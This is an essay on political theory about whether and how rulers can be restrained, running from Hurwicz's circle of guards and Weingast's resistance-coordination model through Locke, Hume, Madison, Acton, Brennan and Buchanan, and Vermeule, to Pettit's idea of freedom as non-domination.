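Hurwicz came to the practical question through an argument among economists about rules. Economists had learned to design procedures, such as ones for sharing the cost of a public park, in which self-interested people would reach a good result as a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy, and nobody gains by changing only their own. Some of his colleagues thought that such a result needs no enforcement, since by definition nobody wants to depart from it.

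Hurwicz denied this, because the definition compares a player's strategy only with the other strategies that the rules allow. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, even if no bidder can gain by changing her bid, one might gain by bribing a clerk to open the envelopes early. He therefore distinguished the legal game, which contains only permitted moves, from the true game, which contains everything people can actually do and the actual consequences. An equilibrium of the legal game may not be an equilibrium of the true one. Someone must also carry out the rules to produce the intended results. When a law creates old-age pensions, for instance, nobody is paid until an agency has checked the claims and collected the money.

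He considered defining successful enforcement very strictly, so that breaking the law is a worse choice for each player whatever the others do. He rejected this as too strong, because a person who is normally law-abiding may lose by staying honest when everyone else cheats. Roger Myerson, an economist who shared the Nobel prize with him, proposed a weaker test in a lecture in his honour. According to Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a set of rules is enforceable if, for every player and every illegal move,

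payoff from some legal move > payoff from the illegal move,

whenever the player expects all the others to act legally. He gives the example of chess, where either player could reach across the board and grab the other's king. People seldom do, because they would lose their reputation in the larger game of life.

Many different sets of rules can pass this test in the same society. A constitution may be words on parchment in a museum, and Myerson points out that anyone could write other rules on a bigger piece of parchment and start acting on them. Other people would stop them by treating it as treason, because each expects the rest to do so. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a focal point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to. Passing the weaker test therefore means only that people will follow the rules while they expect honesty. It doesn't give them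 a reason to return to the rules once they expect everybody to cheat.

### Voters, honest judges and guards in a circle

One of Hurwicz's several replies to Juvenal relies on "intervenors", guardians whose own standards rule out corruption. They are exceptions to the premise that a ruler behaves only under outside restraint. If an intervenor holds the highest post, the chain of guards can safely end with her. But a society has to find her first, and it faces the same difficulties that defeated the admirers of sage kings.

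Hurwicz therefore tried to show that the regress can stop even if nobody is honest. Suppose that police officers are corrupt and their supervisors tolerate it. If the supervisors are elected, the voters can remove them, and have a reason to because they suffer from the corruption. The next supervisors, having seen this, may watch the police more closely out of self-interest. The voters need no further guard above them, since the police already guard them as citizens. Hurwicz assumes that voting is free and that the public is angry enough to vote the supervisors out.

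Ambition can also provide this restraint without elections. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Unelected higher judicial officials arranged a sting operation that ended in arrests, which advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame. But several layers of guardians, each supposed to check the one below, had already taken a share of the bribes, and more layers of the same kind would have meant more people taking a percentage.

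Hurwicz's neatest reply is a circle of guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so all three have someone watching them. The regress, in which each guard needs another above him, assumes that restraint runs in only one direction, and the circle contradicts that premise. However, Hurwicz adds the condition that watching must actually make the watched person honest.

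Three guards who watch one another in a circle can still collude. If guard 1 steals, the circle works only if guard 2 notices and prefers reporting him to taking a share. Guard 3 watches guard 2, but guard 1 watches guard 3, so guard 1 can bribe them both. If the treasure is worth 900 and they split it equally, each gets 300, and they all gain if no outsider ever finds out. If there is a one-in-ten chance that an outsider finds out, and each guard would then lose a job worth 2,000 to him, the expected loss is only 200 each and the theft still pays. With nine guards in the circle, each share falls to 100 and the theft no longer pays, provided that the thief needs all nine.

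Force and threats can break a circle of three guards, as bribery can. Two of them may be able to overpower the third or threaten his family. Bandeira (2024) models a powerful leader with this problem in mind, because constitutional limits usually depend on self-interested people whom the leader can bribe or frighten. A president who faces a court, a legislature and an army may need to win over only one of them.

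Myerson adds that the guards in a real circle must each follow everyone's conduct, through regular meetings or gossip. To judge whether a colleague has done her job, a guard must know whether she properly watched someone else, whose job was to watch yet another person. He concludes that some judgements must be collective, with the whole group hearing the evidence against any member. If the group convicts somebody unfairly, the others will expect the same treatment and start looking after themselves.

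### How a ruler robs one group at a time

Voters and subjects form a much larger circle than three guards, and they rarely meet. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats defending citizens' rights against officials as a coordination problem. Its basic model has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler first decides whether to violate the rights of one or both groups, and the groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. The ruler needs the support of at least one group to stay in power, so resistance succeeds only if both take part.

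Illustrative payoffs show why this is hard. Suppose each group's property is worth 8 to it, the victim of a successful robbery loses 4, and each group that tries to resist loses 1. The ruler gets 4 from holding office and another 4 from each successful robbery, but gets nothing if both groups resist.

If the ruler robs both groups, each is left with 4 if they both submit and 7 if they both resist. A group that resists alone is left with 3. Joint submission and joint resistance can both last, because each group does best by doing what the other does. A group should resist if it thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that the other will join it, since resisting loses it 1 if the other submits and saves it 3 if the other resists.

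A clever ruler robs only B. In the table, A's payoff comes before B's.

| | B submits | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A stands by | 8, 4 | 8, 3 |
| A resists | 7, 4 | 7, 7 |

A is better off by 1 if it stands by, whatever B does. B knows this and submits, because fighting alone would leave it with 3 instead of 4. The ruler ends up with 8 instead of 4. This can happen without anyone being corrupt or stupid. The ruler could make matters worse by giving A a small part of what he takes from B.

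Repetition can change A's mind, since A may be next. Suppose that both groups resist every robbery as long as both have always done so, but that if either ever stands by, nobody resists again. Let *q* be the chance that the ruler will rob A in any later round once that has happened, and let δ be the weight that A gives to each round compared with the one before. Resisting for B's sake costs A 1 now and saves it an expected 4*q* in every later round, so A will help if

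4*q*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

With δ at 0.9, *q* has to be at least 1/36, or just under 3 per cent, so even a fairly small fear for itself is enough to make A defend B. But if A is sure that the ruler will always pick on B, *q* is zero and A won't defend B, however patient it is. A ruler therefore has good reason to choose a permanent victim, such as an unpopular religious minority, and to assure everybody else that they are safe.

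Even groups that want to help each other have to agree about what counts as robbery. Group A may think a special tax on group B is fair, while B calls it theft. If B then refuses to help A over some other grievance, the ruler can rob both in turn. A constitution does not stop the ruler by itself, but it marks a line in advance, so each group knows when the other will expect it to act. Election dates can do the same, because everyone can see at the same time that a ruler has cancelled a vote.

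Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. Charles II had attacked the Whigs, who wanted to keep his Catholic brother James from the throne, while the Tories mostly supported the crown. When James became king, he turned on Tory office-holders and the Church of England as well, and leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. In 1689 the Declaration of Rights listed things a king could not lawfully do, such as raising money without Parliament's consent. A later king who tried one of them could expect both parties to object.

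The model is better at explaining what would keep a constitution in place than how to establish one. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe two decades of largely failed attempts to build legal order in poor and post-communist countries, mostly by copying the courts and codes of rich ones. In their view, the rule of law is an equilibrium of institutions, beliefs and behaviour, so copying the institutions alone won't reproduce it. Ordinary people can do much of the enforcing by refusing to deal with rule-breakers, but only if the rules are clear, stable and open enough for people to agree on whether someone has broken them. Medieval merchants jointly refused to trade in a city that had cheated one of them, which protected them against rulers whom no law bound.

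Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) report in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that most national constitutions fail within two decades. They argue that a lasting constitution must both show people when to resist and lower the stakes of politics for citizens and powerful groups. For example, a group that expects to lose everything at the next election will not defend the rules that let its opponents win.

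Laboratory evidence gives only qualified support to the model's optimistic half. In experiments with a game of this kind, Cason and Mui's *Coordinating Resistance Through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2014) found that repetition alone was "far from sufficient" to deter leaders from taking their subordinates' earnings. Letting the subordinates communicate with each other was critical. People in a laboratory risk a few dollars rather than their lives, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real dictatorships. But the importance of communication fits with dictators' habit of banning meetings and newspapers first.

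### Why a leader needs witnesses

A ruler also depends on the people who carry out his orders. Myerson starts from a result by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, that an official without a conscience stays honest only if she expects to lose more than she gains by abusing her post. High officials face large temptations and are hard to watch, so the ruler has to promise them very large rewards and delay those rewards so that the officials still have something to lose.

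Those promises tempt the ruler to accuse an honest governor of corruption, cancel what he owes her and sell the post to someone else. If governors expect this, the promise of future rewards no longer keeps them honest, and they may as well steal now or rebel. No higher court can settle the dispute, since the ruler is at the top.

Myerson works this out in a model of a provincial governor. The ruler cannot see whether she is corrupt, but he can see crises in her province, which happen more often if she is. Suppose corruption would bring her 30 a year, and a governor averages 0.1 crises a year if honest and 0.4 if corrupt. To keep her honest, each crisis must reduce her expected future rewards by 30/(0.4 − 0.1), or 100. If she could get 500 by rebelling, the ruler must never let those rewards fall below 500, so they must be at least 600 before any crisis.

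Suppose that the governor has 640 to lose when a crisis comes. The penalty should bring this down to 540, but then she would have less than 600 to lose when the next crisis comes. The ruler's best solution is to call her to court, where she cannot rebel, and hold a trial with a partly random result. He reinstates her at 600 with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise dismisses her with nothing, which gives her 540 on average. But the ruler would always rather dismiss her, because a new governor will pay him for the post, so somebody has to make sure that he gives her the chance he promised.

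The other high officials can do this. If they see him cheat one governor, they will stop believing his promises to them, and he will no longer be able to keep any of them honest. Myerson thinks this is why rulers nearly everywhere have kept courts or councils where powerful men could watch how the ruler treated their colleagues. He finds the idea in Xenophon's *Education of Cyrus*, from about 360 BC, whose hero understands that his power depends more on his captains' trust than on the gold in his treasury. *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy* (Myerson, 2015) derives both aristocratic privileges and constitutional limits on monarchs from the ruler's wish to keep down the cost of motivating high officials.

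So a ruler with nobody above him can still have reason to accept restraint, and Hobbes was wrong to think that only a new sovereign could supply it. But Myerson's council protects only the people the ruler needs. A dictator who always keeps his word to his secret police satisfies the model, and peasants whose rebellion would not trouble him get no protection from it. In Weingast's terms, the courtiers are group A and the peasants are group B.

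### What the regress proves

No rule enforces itself, and any guards added at the top would need guards of their own. But this regress doesn't prove that someone must go unrestrained, because people can restrain one another. Soldiers can restrain even an absolute ruler. David Hume observed in 1741 that a sultan might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but had to lead his soldiers like men, by their opinion. In AD 193, Rome's Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus, who kept it for about nine weeks.

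In Hobbes's favor, mutual restraint sometimes breaks down into war. In 1215, Magna Carta set a committee of twenty-five barons over King John, with the power to seize his castles if he broke the charter's terms. The committee was very nearly the judge above the sovereign that Hobbes later warned about. Within three months John persuaded the pope to annul the charter, and civil war followed.

Later versions of the charter left the committee out, and they lasted. John's son Henry III reissued it in 1225 in return for a tax, and later kings confirmed it many times, often because they too needed money. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) starts from the principle that a constitution can be enforced only if it is self-enforcing. The kings needed taxes and their subjects wanted the charter, so each side had some hold over the other without a judge above them both. The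 subjects' hold weakened when the crown needed less money, and it did little for people who had no say in granting taxes.

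## Should rulers be presumed better than other people?

The barons who set a committee over King John assumed that he would break his word if nobody could stop him. Defenders of absolute monarchy assumed that a king would keep his word without restraint, or thought it disloyal to ask whether he would. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), John Locke argued that these defenders trusted kings more than they would ever have trusted their neighbours.

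Locke starts with people who have no government, a condition he calls the state of nature. Each of them may punish anyone who does wrong, which makes each a judge in his own case. Self-love makes people lenient with themselves and their friends, and anger makes them too harsh with everyone else. Locke remarks that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly be just enough to condemn himself for it. Government is the remedy because it gives everybody a known law and a common judge.

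In sections 90 to 94, Locke argues that absolute monarchy is no form of civil government at all. He says two people are still in the state of nature towards each other if they have no judge on earth to whom both can appeal. An absolute prince makes the laws and carries them out, so a subject whom he robs has nowhere to take the complaint. The prince is therefore in the state of nature with his own subjects, just as he is with foreign kings.

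The subjects of an absolute prince are worse off than if they had no government. In the ordinary state of nature, a man can decide for himself whether a neighbour has wronged him, and fight back. Under an absolute prince he loses that liberty and faces someone "corrupted with flattery, and armed with power". The philosopher Eric Mack stresses this comparison in *An Introduction to the Political Thought of John Locke*, arguing that rational people would never set up such a ruler because each of them would lose by it.

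### Polecats, foxes and lions

A royalist could answer that absolute kings do provide laws and judges. Locke agrees that they protect their subjects from one another, but he doubts that they do it out of love. An owner of working animals also stops them from hurting each other, because he profits from their labour. Locke adds that if a subject asks what protects him from the king, the king's friends tell him that merely asking deserves death.

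Section 93 describes what people would have had to agree to when they left the state of nature. Everyone would be under the law except one man, who would keep all his old freedom and gain the power of the state, with no punishment to fear. Locke says this supposes people so foolish that they guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". The polecats and foxes are the neighbours who might rob us, and the lion is the king. Even if the king is no greedier than those neighbours, his power makes him more dangerous.

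The argument has roughly this form:

1. People need government because they favour themselves in their own disputes, and some will injure others if nobody stops them.
2. Rulers are people, and power does not cure these faults.
3. So an unrestrained ruler is likely to favour himself in disputes with his subjects, and may injure them (from 1 and 2).
4. A ruler can do more harm than a private person.
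5. So whoever has reason to want restraints on his neighbours has at least as much reason to want them on his ruler (from 3 and 4).

Locke's support for step 2 is brief. He says that absolute monarchs "are but men", and that history shows absolute power does not make men better. He argues that a man who would have been insolent in the woods of America would probably be no better on a throne, where learned men will justify what he does and soldiers will silence anyone who objects. Locke also points to a recent account of Ceylon, presumably the one by Robert Knox, an English sailor whom the king of Kandy had held captive for nearly twenty years.

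A few bad kings can't show that kings in general are no better than their subjects. But Locke relies on the symmetry assumption, which presumes that kings are like other people, so the royalist has to show that being king makes a man better.

Locke admits that trusting rulers once worked. He thinks people in the earliest societies often gave power to one good man, with no safeguard except his uprightness, and that he usually used it for their benefit. Those societies were poor, so a ruler had little to covet. Later, "successors of another stamp" took over, and people did not feel safe again until an assembly made the laws and its members had to obey them.

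Hobbes could accept the first four steps and still reject restraint, because he feared that a judge above the sovereign would bring back civil war. Step 5 gives people a reason to want restraint, but a greater danger could outweigh that reason. Locke replies that people were safer in the state of nature than under an unrestrained ruler, because a man who judged badly there had to answer to the rest of mankind.

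### Hume's knaves and Madison's angels

Locke's argument assumed only that rulers are no better than other people. David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed a stronger assumption. He reported it as an established maxim that, in designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only for his private interest. Otherwise, he argued, people can rely only on the goodwill of their rulers, which he considered no security at all.

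Hume finds it strange that the maxim that every man must be supposed a knave could be "true in politics" and "false in fact", since most people are not knaves. He explains that people behave worse in groups. A man who cheats for himself risks his honour, but one who cheats for his party is sure of its approval and soon learns to despise what its opponents say. Majority voting makes this worse, because if 51 members of a 101-seat assembly follow their own interests, the assembly acts as if all 101 did.

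Economists would describe this as a change in the incentive to be honest. Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, suggest that a party's reputation is shared property, so a member who damages it bears only part of the loss. Suppose a shopkeeper who cheats a customer loses 100 units of reputation. If a party of fifty loses the same amount by cheating the public, and its members share the loss equally, each loses 2. The same man may then be honest in his shop and dishonest in the senate, without any change in his motives.

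Hume relied on members' private greed, rather than on finding honest members, to restrain the collective greed of the House of Commons. The House controlled the money, so it could have stripped the king of his powers one at a time by attaching conditions to every grant. He says it held back because the king had offices and honours to hand out. Enough members wanted these that the king, with the help of the honest members, could preserve the balance of power. The king's opponents called this corruption. Hume did not defend private bribery, but he thought some royal influence of this kind was necessary to a mixed government.

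In America, Alexander Hamilton took the knave maxim directly from Hume's essay. Locke's weaker premise appears in the same debates. Adrian Vermeule, in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, quotes an opponent of the proposed constitution who wrote as Brutus. Brutus wanted a bill of rights because rulers "have the same propensities as other men". He thought the fears that first led people to set up a government should also lead them to take precautions against it.

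In *Federalist* 51 (1788), James Madison gave the best-known version of the argument that rulers should not be presumed better than other people. He wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", and that if angels governed men, government would need no controls. Because men have to govern men, he argued, the constitution must first enable the government to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. He saw elections as the main control but also wanted "auxiliary precautions".

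Madison's method was to set ambition against ambition. Each branch of government gets the means to resist the others, and its members have a personal motive to use them because their importance depends on the powers of their office. A president who enjoys his authority will veto a bill that takes it away, and a senator who enjoys being courted over appointments will defend the Senate's right to reject them, even if neither cares about the constitution.

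The arrangement fails if a senator's career depends more on the president's party than on the standing of the Senate. He may then give away the Senate's powers to help a president he supports, and his friends would applaud this for the reasons Hume gives in his remarks about party.

Madison didn't think all politicians were knaves. He objected to critics who supposed that Congress would do every mischief it could, and in *Federalist* 55 he wrote that republican government depends on people having some good qualities more than any other form of government does. He meant his precautions for when those qualities failed.

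### Do unchecked rulers always plunder?

James Mill, a Scottish philosopher and ally of Jeremy Bentham, treated Hume's working assumption as a law of human nature. In his *Essay on Government* (1820), he argued that everyone wants to use other people's labour and property for his own pleasure, and that this desire has no natural limit. He concluded that unchecked rulers will take everything above bare subsistence and use terror to keep their subjects obedient. Farrant and Paganelli note that Mill also rejected Hume's balance between king, Lords and Commons because he expected one of them to subjugate the other two.

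Mill acknowledged the awkward case of the Danes, who had made their king absolute and were as well governed as any people in Europe. But other absolute monarchs had been monstrous, so he concluded that experience could not settle the matter and that he would have to reason from the principles of human nature.

Thomas Babington Macaulay, then a young Whig essayist, attacked this method in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1829. He argued that the kings of Denmark were unchecked but had not plundered their subjects, and that Mill could not dismiss this counterexample by citing Nero. Macaulay also objected to Mill's claim that people always act from self-interest. If it means only that people do what they prefer to do, it is true but gives no reason to expect plunder. If it means that they always want more of other people's property, Macaulay thought it was false. A king can have all the bodily pleasures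 he can stand at a cost that even a poor country would barely notice. Beyond that, he may well care more about what people think of him, and robbing them is a bad way to win their good opinion. Macaulay added that even absolute kings feel some shame and some fear of resistance.

He then used Mill's law to argue against Mill's own remedy, an assembly that represented the people. If everyone plunders when he can, a poor majority will vote to plunder the rich.

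Macaulay was right to object to Mill's "always", and Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, later admitted in his *Autobiography* that his father's premises were too narrow. But the restraints Macaulay credits to absolute monarchy are uneven. Fear of resistance protects subjects who can resist, and shame has little effect on a ruler whose courtiers never tell him what people think. The case for restraint also doesn't depend on Mill's law, because it is reasonable to guard against abuse of power even if only some rulers would commit it.

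### Acton reverses the presumption

Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, applied the question to dead rulers. He had critically reviewed two volumes of a history of the papacy by Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman. In an April 1887 letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton complained that Creighton had called the later medieval popes tolerant and enlightened, although popes of that period had set up the Inquisition and given it its own courts, officials and laws.

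Acton refused to judge popes and kings "with a favourable presumption that they did no wrong". He wrote that any presumption should be against the holders of power, and should grow as their power grew. He then wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He added that great men are almost always bad men, and that no heresy is worse than the belief that an office sanctifies its holder.

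Acton's examples show only that a historian who condemns an ordinary murderer should also condemn a royal one. He says that Creighton would hang a man of no position, such as Ravaillac, who murdered Henry IV of France, but would spare Elizabeth I, who reportedly asked a gaoler to kill Mary, Queen of Scots, and William III, who ordered a minister to wipe out a Scottish clan. These cases don't show that a historian should presume a king guilty before looking at the evidence, which a court shouldn't do either.

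Acton's other reason is that "historic responsibility" has to make up for the lack of legal responsibility. No court would try these rulers, so historians should at least judge them severely. This is a reason to investigate rulers more thoroughly, since they can destroy evidence and reward praise more easily than most people can, but it is a weaker reason to believe any particular accusation.

Rulers also have more chances to do terrible things. One of Acton's rules for historians was to base the final judgement of a person on their worst action. Suppose everybody has the same character and commits a serious crime in one grave decision out of a hundred. Someone who faces ten such decisions in a lifetime has about a 10 per cent chance of committing at least one crime. A king who faces three hundred has about a 95 per cent chance. By Acton's rule, nearly all kings would be bad men, even though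 they were no worse in character than their subjects.

### No better, worse, or treated as worse

Locke held that rulers are no better than other people, Acton that they are worse, and Hume that constitutions should treat them as worse whether or not they are. People who defend one of these claims often cite evidence for another.

If nothing in how rulers get power, or in the experience of having it, reliably improves them, that is enough to show that they are no better than other people. Admirers of sage kings pointed to education and careful selection, which may help somewhat.

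Rulers could be worse than other people because power changes them, which experiments can test, or because bad people might be more likely to get power in the first place. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that decent people do not want to rule and agree to it mainly because they fear being ruled by someone worse. Suppose that a tenth of the population is unscrupulous and that unscrupulous people are three times as likely as others to seek office. They will make up a quarter of the candidates. If voters recognise and reject half of them, while accepting the honest candidates, about 14 per cent of those who remain are unscrupulous, so office-holders are somewhat worse than the public. If voters caught four in five, the share would fall to about 6 per cent, and office-holders would be better than the public. Selection can therefore make rulers better or worse than the people they rule, and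 the result may differ between a village council and a military junta.

Neither finding would settle how a constitution should treat rulers. That depends as well on what misplaced trust costs compared with misplaced suspicion.

### The builder's contract

The economist James Buchanan thought that his own profession constantly broke the symmetry assumption. Economists assumed that people in markets were selfish, found that selfishness sometimes led to bad results, and then called on a government of benevolent officials to correct those results. He and Geoffrey Brennan objected to this in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They argued that anyone who compares markets with governments and also changes people's motives cannot tell whether the institutions or the motives produced the difference. Officials may behave differently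 from shopkeepers, but the explanation should lie in what each stands to gain or lose.

As Brennan and Buchanan concede, the symmetry assumption does not prove that people are selfish. It would also hold if everyone were kind. They also set aside the possibility that people change with their roles, so that someone who bargains hard over a house becomes conscientious as a judge. This is a serious omission, because people may really learn new standards from a profession and, if Acton is right, worse ones from holding power. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice* goes further and concludes that all the existing defences of the selfish model in constitutional design fail, including the argument from symmetry.

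Farrant and Paganelli accuse Buchanan of making an exception to his own assumption that people are selfish. He debated the matter with the economist Richard Musgrave, who, on their account, treated private people as knaves and officials as almost angels. Buchanan thought officials were selfish too and wanted constitutional rules to restrain them. Farrant and Paganelli ask who would write and enforce good rules if everyone is selfish. In their view, Buchanan needs angels to do this, whereas Hume relied on a British constitution that had come out of centuries of fighting among knaves.

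People writing long-lasting rules may not know whether they will hold office, which gives even selfish people some reason to be fair. But delegates to a constitutional convention can usually guess which offices they and their friends will hold. Myerson and Weingast have shown how selfish people can also enforce rules on each other.

Brennan and Buchanan have a better argument, which doesn't depend on people being selfish. A client about to pay a builder a large sum in advance, for example, asks about his reputation and wouldn't hire him if she thought he was likely to cheat. Even if she believes he is honest, she can have a lawyer draft the contract as though he were a rogue, because the contract exists to cover the case in which he turns out to be one. Liberty Matters (2013), an online forum, uses the term "the Humean move" for assuming self-interest in this way as a tool for building constitutions.

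The analogy explains why the drafter should think about rogues, but not how much the client should pay for protection. If every builder were honest, the lawyer's fee would be wasted. Brennan and Buchanan addressed this problem in a 1983 article, *Predictive Power and the Choice among Regimes*, and again in the book. They argue that bad rulers do more harm than good rulers do good, so a constitution that suits the average ruler will restrain too little.

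Planning for the average ruler can underestimate the harm that rulers do. Suppose that a ruler's knavishness, *k*, ranges from 0 to 10, and that the harm he does is *k*². If half of all rulers score 0 and half score 10, the average score is 5, and a designer who plans for a ruler with that score will expect 25 units of harm. The average harm is actually (0 + 100)/2, or 50, so to expect the right amount the designer has to plan for a ruler who scores about 7. This fits Brennan and Buchanan's advice to assume that rulers are somewhat closer to the worst case than the evidence about average behaviour suggests, though not necessarily the worst imaginable.

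### What one bad ruler costs

The same reasoning applies when a country has to choose between restraint and trust without knowing what sort of ruler it will get. Suppose restraint makes a good ruler less useful, because he sometimes has to wait for permission or abandon a good plan, but prevents most of the damage a bad one would do.

| | Good ruler | Bad ruler | Average if one in ten is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
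| Without restraint | +10 | −200 | −11 |
| With restraint | +6 | −20 | +3.4 |

Nine good rulers out of ten do not make up for the tenth. If *p* is the share of bad rulers, restraint prevents 180 units of harm with probability *p* and loses 4 units of benefit the rest of the time, so it pays when

180*p* > 4(1 − *p*),

that is, when more than about 2.2 per cent of rulers are bad. A country could believe that 97 of its rulers in every hundred were good and still be right to restrain them all.

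This result depends mostly on the −200 assigned to an unrestrained bad ruler. If such a ruler did only 30 units of harm, restraint would prevent 10 of them and would not be worthwhile until about 29 per cent of rulers were bad. It therefore matters whether rulers can do so much more harm than good. There is some reason to think they can, since a ruler can start a war in an afternoon, while prosperity takes years to build and needs other people's cooperation. The imbalance is presumably smaller for a parks commissioner than for a head of state with an army.

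Restraint is also worthwhile only if bad rulers obey the rules often enough. Suppose one ruler in ten is bad, and bad rulers ignore the rules four times out of five. The expected saving then falls from 18 to 3.6, which equals the country's loss from hampering its good rulers. If bad rulers ignore a constitution more often than that, it does more harm than good, because it still hampers the good rulers.

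### Precautions with risks of their own

Now suppose that restraint turns the good ruler's +6 into −30. Perhaps he needs an army quickly and cannot raise one, or the controls insult honest officials until they stop trying. With one ruler in ten bad, the average under restraint is −29, much worse than the −11 without it. Restraint now pays only if

180*p* > 40(1 − *p*),

or when more than about 18 per cent of rulers are bad. The rulers in the earlier selection example, of whom about 14 per cent were unscrupulous, fall between the two thresholds. Restraining them would be wise in the first case and a mistake in the second, although their characters are the same in both.

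Vermeule, a professor at Harvard Law School, presses this kind of objection. He first gives the strongest case for precaution. If designers can estimate how many rulers are bad, they may give extra weight to the harm those rulers do. If they can't, they may prefer the constitution whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. In the example, maximin favours restraint even in the second case, because −30 is better than −200. It would still favour restraint if only one ruler in a million were bad, even though the country could then expect almost +10 without restraint and almost −30 with it.

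Some opponents of the American constitution reasoned similarly. Brutus proposed as an axiom that the people should never authorise their rulers to do anything that would injure the people if done. Henry Lee complained in the Virginia debates that the constitution's opponents kept objecting to possibilities without considering probabilities.

In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule groups objections to precautions against abuses of power by how those precautions can go wrong. A precaution may be futile, expose people to another danger, or bring about the danger it was meant to prevent. It may also sometimes be better to punish an abuse after it happens than to rule out every chance of it beforehand.

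The argument over standing armies produced several of these replies. Many of the constitution's opponents wanted to forbid an army in peacetime, because a ruler could use it to seize power. Hamilton answered that Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had both needed to raise troops against insurrections, and that a written ban would give way to necessity. He added that a country that obeyed the ban could not prepare for an invasion until the enemy had arrived. And if fear of a national army prevented the union, each state would keep its own standing army against the others, and its executive would grow more powerful.

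Congress got its power to raise armies, with a two-year limit on funding. According to Vermeule, standing armies did not become a regular feature of the federal government until after the Civil War, which suggests that the stricter ban was unnecessary. This history is weaker evidence about whether the ban would have been harmful.

Vermeule raises a similar worry about checks on presidents. If a president needs the agreement of too many other people, urgent reforms may keep failing until the public welcomes a strongman who promises to remove the obstacles. Some political scientists think this happened in Latin America. Others reply that unstable countries were more likely to choose presidential government to begin with, so the system may not have caused the dictatorships. Vermeule accepts that the evidence is uncertain, but he points out that anyone who takes precautions against uncertain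 disasters should worry about this one too.

He concludes that designers should weigh all the risks, including those of restraint, and should accept some abuse of power so that government can be useful. He finds the same idea in *Federalist* 41, where Madison says that any power to advance the public happiness involves a discretion that someone may abuse. For example, a town that barred its fire brigade from entering houses without the owner's consent would prevent every wrongful entry, but more people would die in fires.

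Vermeule's calculation does not restore the presumption, which Locke and Acton attacked, that rulers are better than other people. A restraint can do more harm than good even when the ruler is no better than anybody else, and the calculation can recommend strict rules when abuse would be catastrophic and the rules do little harm. A defender of precaution may answer that the weighing will not be impartial, because the public mostly learns what harm a restraint does from the officials bound by it, who have an interest in exaggerating that harm. Vermeule replies that biases run in both directions, since frightened citizens and ambitious opponents can exaggerate the danger of tyranny. But the ruler usually has the secret reports and the larger staff, and if he also decides how much restraint his country can tolerate, he is again a judge in his own case.

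## Is unrestrained power wrong even in good hands?

The arguments for restraint so far depend on what a ruler might do with power. If a country somehow knew that its ruler was good and would stay good, those arguments would be much weaker. But Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher at Princeton, has long argued that people under an unrestrained ruler are unfree even if the ruler never harms them.

His central example is a slave with a kindly master. She lets him live where he likes, work when he likes and say what he thinks, and she never threatens him. If freedom means that other people do not interfere, as many liberals have thought, this slave is about as free as anyone. But he does all this only with her permission, and he could do nothing if she withdrew it. The Romans called this dependence on a master's will *dominatio*. As Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination*, they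 contrasted the slave with the *liber*, or free person, who could make a standard range of choices regardless of what anyone else wanted. Philosophers who take this kind of freedom as their political ideal are called republicans, a name unrelated to the American party.

Marriage in nineteenth-century Britain and America worked in much the same way. Lovett and Pettit (2019) note in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that some husbands were kind and others cruel, but law and custom gave both great power over their wives. A kind man's wife was better off than a cruel man's, but she too had her freedoms only as long as he stayed kind.

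### The parts of domination

Pettit defines domination in terms of interference. Someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, by replacing it with a worse one (usually by attaching a penalty), by misrepresenting it, or by credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will. An employer who can fire a clerk for her political opinions dominates her choice to speak, even if he lets his staff say what they like.

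The dominator has to know about this power, since a person who doesn't realise he could interfere isn't really able to. The person under it doesn't have to know, and may learn only years later that someone could have ruined her and conclude that she was less free than she thought.

Not every dominated choice is worth a complaint. Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and making contracts, which the law should define so that everyone can exercise them at the same time. Under his "eyeball test", people count as free if they are secure enough in these liberties to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test doesn't require perfect protection, and sometimes the prospect of disgrace is enough to restrain a rich neighbour.

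A person can also interfere with someone without dominating them. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When she refuses him a drink that evening, she interferes with his choice but does not dominate him, because she is following terms he set.

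A dominator's conscience doesn't count as a restraint in Pettit's theory, because it is part of the will that the dominated person depends on. Simpson quotes Pettit as writing, "Freedom requires independency of the will of others, even the goodwill of others."

### What makes power arbitrary?

Republicans usually describe a dominator's power as arbitrary, but they disagree about what would stop it from being so.

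Frank Lovett argued in his earlier work that power is arbitrary unless effective rules constrain it and everyone concerned knows them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) quotes his test case, in which a powerful group rules the rest of society for its own benefit. The weaker groups cannot overthrow it, but they persuade it to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The privileges remain just as unfair, but Lovett thought this reduced domination because the powerful could no longer act on a whim. He was willing to say that even apartheid might have stopped being domination, though it would still have been oppressive, if its officials had kept strictly to explicit rules. Samuel Arnold and John Harris, in *What is arbitrary power?* (2017), reply that his view implies that a rule requiring the expulsion of minority students removes domination.

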